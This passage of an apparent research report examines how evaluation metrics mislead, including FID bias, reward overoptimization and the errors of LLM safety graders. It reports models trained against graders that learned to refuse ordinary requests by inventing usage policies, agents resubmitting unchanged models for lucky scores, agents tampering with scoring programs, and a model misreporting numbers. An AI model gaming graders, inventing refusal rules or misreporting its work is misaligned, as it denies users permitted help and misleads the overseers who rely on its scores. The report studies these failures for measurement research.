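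Gao and colleagues attribute hacking to the fixed target. Their method, AdvFD, adds a network that keeps learning. The generator learns to reduce its distance from real images in that network's features, and the network then learns to increase it, which exposes flaws that the fixed networks miss. The network could also increase the distance simply by scaling up its features, since multiplying them all by c multiplies the distance by c². To prevent this, they rescale the features so that real images always have a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction. On JiT-B, AdvFD lowered the average FDr over the three outside networks from 8.45 to 6.03. With the added network frozen, the average was 8.71, so the benefit came from continuing to train it.

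### What it predicts for graders

Developers can optimize a language model against a grader by training on the grader's scores, or by keeping whichever version scores best. The image results predict that the early gains will be real and that later ones will appear only in that grader's scores. Held-out graders, which played no part in the optimization, should reveal the change.

The prediction is wrong if scores from held-out graders keep improving along with the training grader's scores, or if they never improve. The part about held-out graders is also wrong if they score outputs highly that people can see are bad.

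### Reward models

The longest record comes from reward models, which are closely related to graders. A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them, and developers train chatbots to raise that score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when this training goes too far. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

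For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in gold score follows

gain = d (α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, a measure of how far optimization has moved the model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain is 1 at d = 1, peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and returns to zero at about 7.4. Beyond that, the model is worse than the original. This decline doesn't show up in the proxy's own score, because optimizing a fixed reward model almost always raises that score, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

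Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the proxy's training data. In their simplified model, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain can't exceed

σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the limit on KL divergence during optimization, M is the number of labeled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, more optimization can produce real improvement. Once the data term is smaller, more optimization can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 1,000 to a million comparisons roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by about 41%.

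Aouad and colleagues tested the resulting law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. This study and the 2022 one both fit the first two parts of the prediction, but both used another model's score as the "truth" and tested general answer quality rather than safety.

### Graders that reason

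Language models acting as graders show the same pattern, with an important exception. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller graders on its scores. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained chat models to get high scores from these graders.

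With graders that scored immediately, the training score kept rising while the gold grader's score began to fall, as predicted. The chat models trained with reasoning graders scored very well with the gold grader too. Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that the models had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing a usage policy, to invent a policy that fit the request, and to add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

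The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, a small Llama model trained this way beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. So held-out graders don't always reveal the change. GPT-4.1 and the gold grader may have been poor choices, since OpenAI built both and the reasoning graders had learned by imitating the gold grader's reasoning. A less closely related grader might have caught the trick, but in this case it was caught only when people read the outputs.

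After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning graders agreed with the gold standard to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers. A large difference between them appeared only when a model optimized against them, so ordinary validation would have given little warning.

### AI agents that train models to pass safety tests

The most direct safety evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which teams of AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

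The score measures how much of the available improvement a method achieves. For each benchmark it is (new score − old score) / (1 − old score), so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 achieves half of the available improvement. The total is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Some benchmarks use language-model graders and others use fixed rules.

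Two held-out measures in Chen and colleagues' study show that the early gains were real, at least for these small models. The first was a benchmark that the agents never saw, though for some failures it was only another part of a benchmark they were already optimizing, such as a different set of games. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The second was a Petri audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and grader, which found improvement for almost every failure.

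For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking. Lower audit scores are safer.

| Method's position on the benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Above that, the benchmark scores kept rising while the audit scores leveled off without clearly getting worse. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is thin. On deception, the difference between the middle method and the winner is well within the margin of error, and Chen and colleagues point out that such small models may already have been as safe as they could get.

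Results on optimized and held-out benchmarks differed much more when the agents optimized a single benchmark, so the held-out tests revealed the problem immediately. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for, but widened the gap by 11.9% on one held-out benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on another. On jailbreaks, three teams each optimized a different benchmark and made progress on it, but the average change for each team's winning method on held-out benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero on a scale of 0 to 1.

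### Refusing more

The jailbreak teams also found that they could score well by making the model refuse too much, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a set of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the minimum of 58%.

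The same thing happened in two runs, each a week long, in which the agents optimized Petri audit scores directly on larger models. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the version with the highest overall score, 48.0, refused too much. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 versions that Chen and colleagues rejected, 69 had failed the refusal check. Another check screened for meaningless text, because the grader rates it as harmless.

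The refusal check used the same grader and conversations as the safety scores, so it wasn't a held-out grader. It worked because it measured something different. But it also had a passing threshold, and the search could push results right up to it. On both larger models, the winner passed narrowly, in one case by 0.001 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily have been luck.

A check can also miss harm caused by training. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues tested whether the small models could still follow precise instructions. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so each method passed, but all ten scores would be unlikely to fall if the training had no effect.

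### Choosing by score

A developer can optimize against a grader without training on its scores, for example by saving ten versions of a model and releasing the one with the best safety score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested a simple form of this, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar to the one under training. Aouad and colleagues also found that their law held for this kind of selection.

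Selection adds a problem that has nothing to do with the grader's blind spots. If 150 equally good models take a test with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 5 points too high. When the models do differ, and both the true differences and the errors follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

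If the true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, 80% of the lead is real. If the search has narrowed to models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, 20% is real. Late gains are therefore less trustworthy than early ones, even with an unbiased grader. Rerunning the same test on the winner removes this inflation, but not inflation caused by a blind spot.

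Each winner reported in Chen and colleagues' study was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases the result upward. They also caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked well.

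### When training and evaluation share a grader

How much this affects the safety scores that developers publish depends on whether the graders behind those scores also helped to shape the model. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, disclose a case in which the graders did. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and choose among more than 50 attempts based on their results on a Petri audit. The best attempt scored 65%, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The search was optimizing for that audit, so the gap might be wider on a different one.

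The system card for Mythos 5.1 shows that Anthropic also uses graded tasks about alignment and harmlessness to train its released models. To judge how much to discount a published audit score, outsiders would need to know how much those training graders share with the audit's grader, including the underlying model and the rubric. A direct test would score several checkpoints from one training run with both the training grader and an unrelated one, as Gao and colleagues did with Inception and CLIP. Until a developer publishes such a comparison, it remains unclear whether the prediction holds for released models.

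## Rankings that change with the number of samples

FID can rank two generators in the wrong order even if nobody has trained on it or picked a winner from 150 attempts. Its value depends on how many images a researcher generates, and some papers use 50,000 while others use 10,000. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that using the same number for every generator isn't enough to fix this, because a limited sample can inflate one generator's FID more than another's.

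### Why a small sample inflates FID

Suppose real photographs average 5 on some feature, and a generator's pictures also average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The true squared distance between the two averages is zero. The average of only four generated pictures will miss 5 by about 1, sometimes above and sometimes below. Over many repeats these misses would cancel out, but FID squares them first, so none are negative. The squared distance therefore averages 2²/4 = 1 instead of zero. With 400 pictures, it averages 0.01.

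The same thing happens with any curved function of a sample average. Let m be the true average, v the variance of a single sample, and G the function that turns an average into a score. The average of N samples misses m by some error e, which has a mean of zero and a mean square of v/N. For small errors,

G(m + e) ≈ G(m) + e G′(m) + ½ e² G″(m)

Over many repeats the middle term averages out to zero, but the last one doesn't:

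average score ≈ true score + C/N, where C = ½ v G″(m)

G″ measures how sharply the function curves. For a squared distance, G″ is 2, so C equals v, which is 4 in the example. FID combines 2,048 averages with about two million variances and covariances, all estimated from the generated pictures, so its C can be very large.

C also differs between generators, because v is the variance of the generator's own pictures. A generator that made the same picture every time would have a v of zero, and a single picture would give its exact average. In this part of the formula, the penalty is larger for more varied generators, so a small sample can favor the generator with less variety.

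### Two generators that change places

In an invented example, one generator has a true FID of 10 and a C of 50,000. A slightly worse one has a true FID of 10.5 and a C of 20,000.

| Images from each generator | FID of the better generator | FID of the worse generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| 50,000 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 10.5 |

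With fewer than 60,000 images, the worse generator gets the better score. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every sample of the same size has the same bias. When Chong and Forsyth calculated FID 50 times for each of five generators, using 50,000 images each time, the standard deviations were only 0.04 to 0.06, but scores that vary this little can still be a full point too high.

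They also trained two copies of DCGAN, a simple GAN design, with the same architecture and found that their ranking changed with the number of samples. The first had the lower FID at one sample size, the two tied at another, and the second had the lower FID at a third. For every generator they tested, FID plotted against 1/N was close to a straight line, as the formula implies, but the slopes were very different.

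Comparisons at a fixed number of images can be reliable when the generators are far apart, so Chong and Forsyth go too far in concluding that none are. In the invented example, using 50,000 images inflates one score by 1.0 and the other by 0.4, which can reverse the ranking only if the true gap is smaller than 0.6. But many recent generators have an FID of about 1.5 or lower, so their scores often differ by less than that.

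### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

The straight line also offers a way out, because a researcher can extend it to the point where 1/N is zero. Chong and Forsyth's procedure has four steps:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their Inception features.
2. Calculate FID for 15 random subsets of different sizes, from 5,000 images up to all 50,000.
3. Fit a straight line to these FIDs plotted against 1/N.
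4. Take the line's value at 1/N = 0 as the FID for an unlimited sample.

The better generator in the example would score 12 with 25,000 images and 11 with 50,000. Halving 1/N lowers the score by one point, so reducing it the rest of the way to zero should lower the score by one more, to 10. The worse generator would score 11.3 and then 10.9, which extrapolates to 10.5, so the extrapolated scores rank the two correctly.

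Nobody can check the extrapolated score against an infinite sample, so Chong and Forsyth tested the line by using it to predict FID at 100,000 images. The predictions were very close to the measured values. The extrapolated score still has some bias. Bińkowski and colleagues had already proved that no estimate of FID from a fixed number of images can be unbiased for every distribution. But the remaining bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/N², and it was very small in these experiments.

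IS has the opposite bias, so small samples lower it. The generator of cats and dogs has a true score of 1.44. With a single picture, the overall class mix is the same as that picture's class probabilities, so the score is 1. With two pictures, the score is 1.44 if there is one of each animal and 1 if both are the same, for an average of 1.22. The usual practice of splitting the pictures into ten batches makes the bias worse, because it depends on the size of each batch.

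### Failure rates and grader error

The derivation also predicts which safety scores should drift with the number of samples. A plain average has no curvature, so its C is zero, and adding prompts of the same kind should make an average failure rate more precise without pushing it up or down. A curved score should drift, and by different amounts for different models. This prediction would be wrong if plain failure rates rose or fell steadily as testers added prompts, or if curved scores stayed the same.

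The ASR is a plain average, in which each reply counts as 1 if the grader flags it and 0 if it doesn't. A test with 100 prompts gives a noisier ASR than one with 10,000, but the result is no higher or lower on average. FID's small-sample bias therefore doesn't carry over to the most common safety score. (It does carry over to some others. The AI agents that searched for safer training methods worked toward a geometric mean of several benchmarks, which is curved, so small test sets should lower it on average.)

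An ASR has a different bias, which comes from the grader's errors. As the formula for reported ASR shows, the observed rate adds the grader's false alarms to the failures it catches. Neither share depends on the number of prompts, so a larger test doesn't shrink the bias. Suppose model A truly fails 2% of the time and model B fails 1% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 99% on A's replies but only 97% on B's, perhaps because B often declines and then adds safety advice that the grader mistakes for instructions. The observed rates are

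A: 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.78%

B: 0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.87%

The safer model looks worse, and a larger test only makes this wrong ranking look more certain. With about 2,100 prompts per model, the gap between A and B is twice its standard error (the typical size of the error that chance introduces), which is the usual threshold for calling a difference real. With 10,000 prompts per model, the gap is more than four times its standard error. Unlike the two image generators, which are ranked correctly once there are enough images, A and B will stay in the wrong order however many prompts are added.

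Such a mistake could affect whether a model is released. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company says a model is safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations, and it uses these scores to help decide whether to release the model.

Someone who knows the grader's error rates can work backward to the true rate, p:

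p = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A this gives (2.78% − 1%) / 0.89 = 2%, and for B it gives (3.87% − 3%) / 0.87 = 1%. This calculation needs separate error rates for each model, and it is very sensitive to small mistakes in them. If a tester took B's specificity to be 98% instead of 97%, B's corrected rate would be 2.1%, and B would rank behind A again. At 96%, the corrected rate would be negative. Estimating specificity this precisely takes a lot of human labels.

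Even a fairly accurate grader can hide most of a real improvement when failures are rare. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying, to detect users seeking harmful help. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of conversations were harmful by the stronger classifier's standard, the system would flag 1.77% of all conversations. If the harmful share fell by half, the system would still flag 1.39%, a decrease of only about 22%.

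### When one flagged reply counts as a failure

Some tests let an attacker try the same request many times and count it as a success if the grader flags any of the replies. Real attackers can try again too, so this is a reasonable thing to measure. But the score is now a curved function of the flag rate. If q is the chance that the grader flags a single try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one flag in N tries = 1 − (1 − q)^N

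For a model that never actually fails, q is the grader's false positive rate. The table compares such a model with one that fails once in 1,000 tries, using a grader with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent, and a sensitivity of 90%.

| Tries | Model that never fails | Model that fails once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 17.3% |
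| 1,000 | 63.2% | 85.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 10,000 tries, the test can't distinguish a perfectly safe model from one that fails. In practice, the tries are not fully independent. A grader that wrongly flags one reply will probably wrongly flag similar replies to the same request, so its false alarms will be concentrated on fewer requests and the inflation will be smaller than in the table. Still, an audit against human labels found that repeated sampling inflates ASR.

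Two models can also swap ranks without any grader error. Suppose one model always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest, so it scores 10% however many times the attacker tries. A second model has a 2% chance of complying with any request on any try. It scores 2% after one try, 9.6% after five, 11.4% after six and 26% after 15, so it looks safer than the first model only up to five tries. This is the closest match to the two DCGANs, except that neither order is wrong. A developer worried about casual misuse might care most about the first try, but later tries matter more when attackers are persistent.

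The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes scores of this kind from a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the tracker, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

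A false positive rate of 0.1% per attack would produce a false positive rate of about 1.5% over 15 attacks. That is negligible beside Nemotron's score but would make up most of Argon's. How much this matters depends on how a test detects success, because a program that checks for one specific action by the agent may produce almost no false positives.

The same contrast appears in single attempts. Gray Swan counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts in its public red-teaming, where people try to make models misbehave. A false positive rate of 0.1% would explain only about 5,700 of those successes, or less than 4%. But attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model in the November 2026 competition, succeeded only 0.3% of the time, and the same false positive rate would explain a third of those successes.

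### Reading a table of low cheating rates

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, so it shouldn't drift with the number of runs. The ranking could still be wrong because of chance or errors in deciding what counts as cheating.

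Chance is harder to assess than it looks. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios are spread over 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Five runs of one variant are not five independent pieces of evidence, since an agent that finds a loophole once is likely to find it again. The standard error that allows for this is

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

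Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. Suppose a model cheats in 4% of runs, over 25 scenarios with five runs each. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points if the runs are independent and 3.0 if ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.5, raising the number of runs per scenario from five to 100 would lower the standard error only to 2.8 points, but doubling the number of scenarios instead would lower it to 2.1.

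Strong clustering does occur in tests of cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, but almost all the cheating came from two environments. The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the task. In one environment, adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Running one version of that prompt a thousand times would measure the rate for that version very precisely, but it wouldn't show that different wording would change the rate.

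For Opus 5.5, Gray Swan's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is the usual 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Treating all the models as if they had 140 independent runs gives a rough idea of which differences are real:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
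| Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 points | 2.4 points |

Only the last difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. The models all faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario might reveal smaller differences.

The tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is just as uncertain. On the Goodhart Labs benchmark, peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2. Gray Swan's interval includes both 2% and 6%, so the true rates could differ by that much. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so both results could be right.

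Headlines often omit this uncertainty. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The headline of a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), named GPT-5.4 as the worst of five models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 points even if every run was independent. The gap between GPT-5.4, at 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which had the lowest rate at 7.8%, is much harder to explain by chance.

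### Who decides what counts as cheating

Error bars don't account for mistakes in labeling the runs. Gray Swan's overview of the tracker defines the cheating rate but doesn't specify whether a person, a program or a language model decides which runs count as cheating. Two government institutes have described how they made this decision in similar work. One of them, AISI, used a language model that read everything an agent thought and did. Its researchers revised this grader several times to reduce false positives and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found. They treated the resulting rates as lower bounds because the grader could still miss some cheating, but that holds only if it misses more cases than it wrongly flags.

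The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had people check every case of successful cheating that its tool detected. If the reviewers' judgments are correct, this raises specificity to 100%, and the observed rate becomes sensitivity × p. False alarms can then no longer reverse a ranking or accumulate over repeated tries. The review doesn't recover cases the tool missed, and NIST describes its figures as detections by a particular tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

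Skipping that check can lead to wrong conclusions. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* covers a study in which a model caught about 98% of the cheating in agents' logs, but AI auditors produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A cheating rate based on the raw flags would be about two and a half times the true rate. Human reviewers can also dismiss flags that are correct. When peralice skimmed the runs in which a grader had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the flags looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

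The formula for reported ASR also works for cheating rates, and it gives a rough idea of how large the labeling errors would have to be to change Gray Swan's ranking. The false positive rate on GPT-6.2 Astra's honest runs can't have been much above 0.8%, or its reported cheating rate would have been higher. If Fable 5.2's true cheating rate were also 0.8%, the false positive rate on its honest runs would have to be about 3.4%, assuming a sensitivity of 90%. Missed cheating could also close the gap, since GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate could be as high as 4.1% if four out of five of its cheating runs went undetected.

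Misses on that scale are plausible, because audits of cheating have produced very different totals. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits on cybersecurity tasks. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the Cybench benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited each of 1,518 runs by 22 models and found that, with ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The three audits covered different models and counted different things, so missed cases can't explain the whole difference, but the difference is far larger than any sampling error.

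Evaluators can make such differences easier to trace. NIST recommends that those who can't share their transcripts at least share how they ran the tests and how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes results separately for each model and environment, which lets outsiders see whether a low average comes from a few bad environments or from occasional cheating everywhere.

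## The same outputs scored by different networks

Audits of cheating can give different totals only because they cover different models and tasks. A cleaner test keeps the outputs fixed and changes only the scoring network. Barratt and Sharma did this for IS, running three versions of the Inception network on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Version of the network | IS, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet |
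|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, PyTorch | 9.74 | 63.7 | 77.2% |
| Inception v3, Keras | 10.85 | 65.9 | 77.7% |
| Inception v2, TensorFlow | 11.24 | 63.0 | 75.6% |

The three networks classify photographs almost equally well, yet the highest CIFAR-10 score is 15% above the lowest. Barratt and Sharma point out that such differences can easily account for a leading generator's advantage over its rivals. There is also no simple way to convert scores between networks, because the TensorFlow version gives the highest score for CIFAR-10 and the lowest for ImageNet.

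Accuracy depends only on whether the network's top class is the right one, whereas IS uses all the probabilities. The classifier in the cat-and-dog example was 90% sure of each picture, which gave a score of 1.44. A classifier that was only 80% sure would still get every picture right, but the score would be 1.21. (FDr6 averages over six networks, so it depends less on any one of them.)

### Resizing and compressing the images

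FID can change even if the network stays the same. The Inception network takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, so software has to shrink larger ones first. Good software blends all the pixels in each area. The crudest method keeps only one pixel out of every few, which leaves jagged edges and false patterns, known as aliasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the standard FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow came close to the crude method, because they blended only a few neighboring pixels however much they shrank a picture.

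To measure the effect, Parmar and colleagues shrank the same face photographs in different ways and calculated the FID between the resized sets, which should have been zero. They then did the same with faces from StyleGAN2, a leading generator.

| Shrinking method | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, real photographs shrunk by the first method | StyleGAN2, same method for both |
|---|---|---|---|
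| Bicubic, blends fully | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Bilinear, blends fully | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Keeps single pixels | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The large errors come from mixing resizing methods, which can happen when one group publishes the statistics for the real photographs and another shrinks its generated images with different software. If both sets are resized the same way, the choice of method changes the score by at most 0.31, which is still noticeable because recent generators usually differed by less than 1 on these faces. The cruder methods also give better scores, probably because they discard detail that would help tell generated faces from real ones.

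JPEG compression affects FID even more. When Parmar and colleagues saved real faces as JPEG files at a common default quality, the FID between the compressed and uncompressed versions was about 21, though the two look almost identical. Compression can also improve a score. They trained StyleGAN2 on JPEG photographs of churches, and its FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48 when they lightly compressed its output. The generator hadn't changed, but its images now had more of the compression marks found in the real photographs.

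Image-processing details can affect which model a researcher chooses. In one test by Parmar and colleagues, the checkpoint with the best FID depended on how the images were shrunk. They released a standard program, Clean-FID, so that everyone could process images the same way.

### Equal accuracy, different rates

If safety graders have the same weakness, changing the grader or a detail of its setup should move a safety score by more than the differences developers report between models, even when the graders look equally accurate. For scale, the harmless response rates that Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by 1.67 points. The prediction is wrong if equally accurate graders give nearly the same score to the same replies.

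Simple arithmetic shows that this could happen. With false alarms and misses both counted as shares of all replies,

reported rate = true rate + false alarms − misses

accuracy = 1 − (false alarms + misses)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful, so the true failure rate is 20%, and two graders each make 100 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. If all of one grader's mistakes are misses, its reported failure rate is 10%. If all of the other grader's mistakes are false alarms, its reported rate is 30%. At 90% accuracy, the reported rate can therefore be off by up to 10 points in either direction.

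### Eight graders and the same 900 replies

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested this directly. The study rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in nine published jailbreak styles, such as a story, a persona or a question about the past. Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, each answered all 900 prompts. Eight graders then used the same rubric to sort the replies into refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Compliance meant giving the harmful information in specific, usable form, and evasion meant neither refusing nor giving it.

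The reference grade was the majority of three gradings by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often each grader found compliance and how often its category matched the reference.

| Grader | Compliance, Qwen | Agreement, Qwen | Compliance, Gemma | Agreement, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 66.7% | 0.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 76.6% | 5.7% | 83.2% |
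| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 81.0% | 7.4% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | reference | 14.2% | reference |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 81.0% | 19.9% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 84.9% | 17.9% | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 78.8% | 18.2% | 87.3% |

On Qwen's replies, compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of Gemma's 900 replies compliant, yet it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of them. Agreement could be this high because the reference labeled only 128 replies compliant. A grader that missed all 128 but matched the reference on everything else would agree on (900 − 128)/900, or 85.8%. A program that labeled every reply a refusal would agree on 71.6%.

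The problem also affects larger, stronger graders. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 5 each agreed with the reference on 81.0% of Qwen's replies, but the compliance rate was 12.2% with Llama as the grader and 22.0% with Opus. Agreement alone gives no reason to prefer either grader, yet the choice changes the score by almost 10 percentage points.

Without the three smallest graders, the highest compliance rate was 2.0 times the lowest on Qwen's replies and 2.7 times the lowest on Gemma's. On two further sets of 900 replies, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.8. Even the narrower range on Qwen's replies, from 12.2% to 24.8%, is several times wider than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

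### How the small graders missed compliance

The small graders mostly labeled compliant replies as evasive. Of the 128 compliant replies the reference found among Gemma's, Llama 3.1 8B labeled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal. The writing style seems to be the main reason. The reference found 26 compliant replies among Qwen's answers to prompts framed as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognized none, Llama 3.3 70B recognized two, and gpt-oss-20b recognized all 26. Similarly, when Eiras and colleagues rewrote unsafe answers as stories, HarmBench's classifier missed three times as many.

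The rubric may have contributed. Graders were supposed to judge substance instead of form, but the rubric also described evasion as deflecting into fiction, a general overview or disclaimers, without usable harmful detail. A grader that overlooked the condition about harmful detail would label most harmful stories as evasive.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than gpt-oss-120b. The graders that avoided the problem were either larger or wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the small ones answered with a single word. Bin Safi didn't test whether letting the small graders reason would help. A fourth small grader, Mistral 7B, had the same problem. It recognized two of the 152 compliant replies from Qwen and none of the 128 from Gemma.

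The study has a single author and no ground truth, so it can't establish which grader was right. Some graders also come from the same developer as a tested model, which could bias their scores. Volunteers labeled a small sample of the replies, and after weighting, their labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma. These are closer to the rates from the graders that found the most compliance. But the volunteers worked from different instructions, which counted a harmful method as given even if the reply mentioned it only briefly. The Gemma estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 18.8% to 40.8%.

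### Whether the ranking survives

Researchers often accept a biased grader because they assume the bias affects every model alike. *Objective Matters* (2026), for example, used one grader to compare training methods on legal and cybersecurity tasks, and states that "any systematic judge bias is expected to affect all methods similarly".

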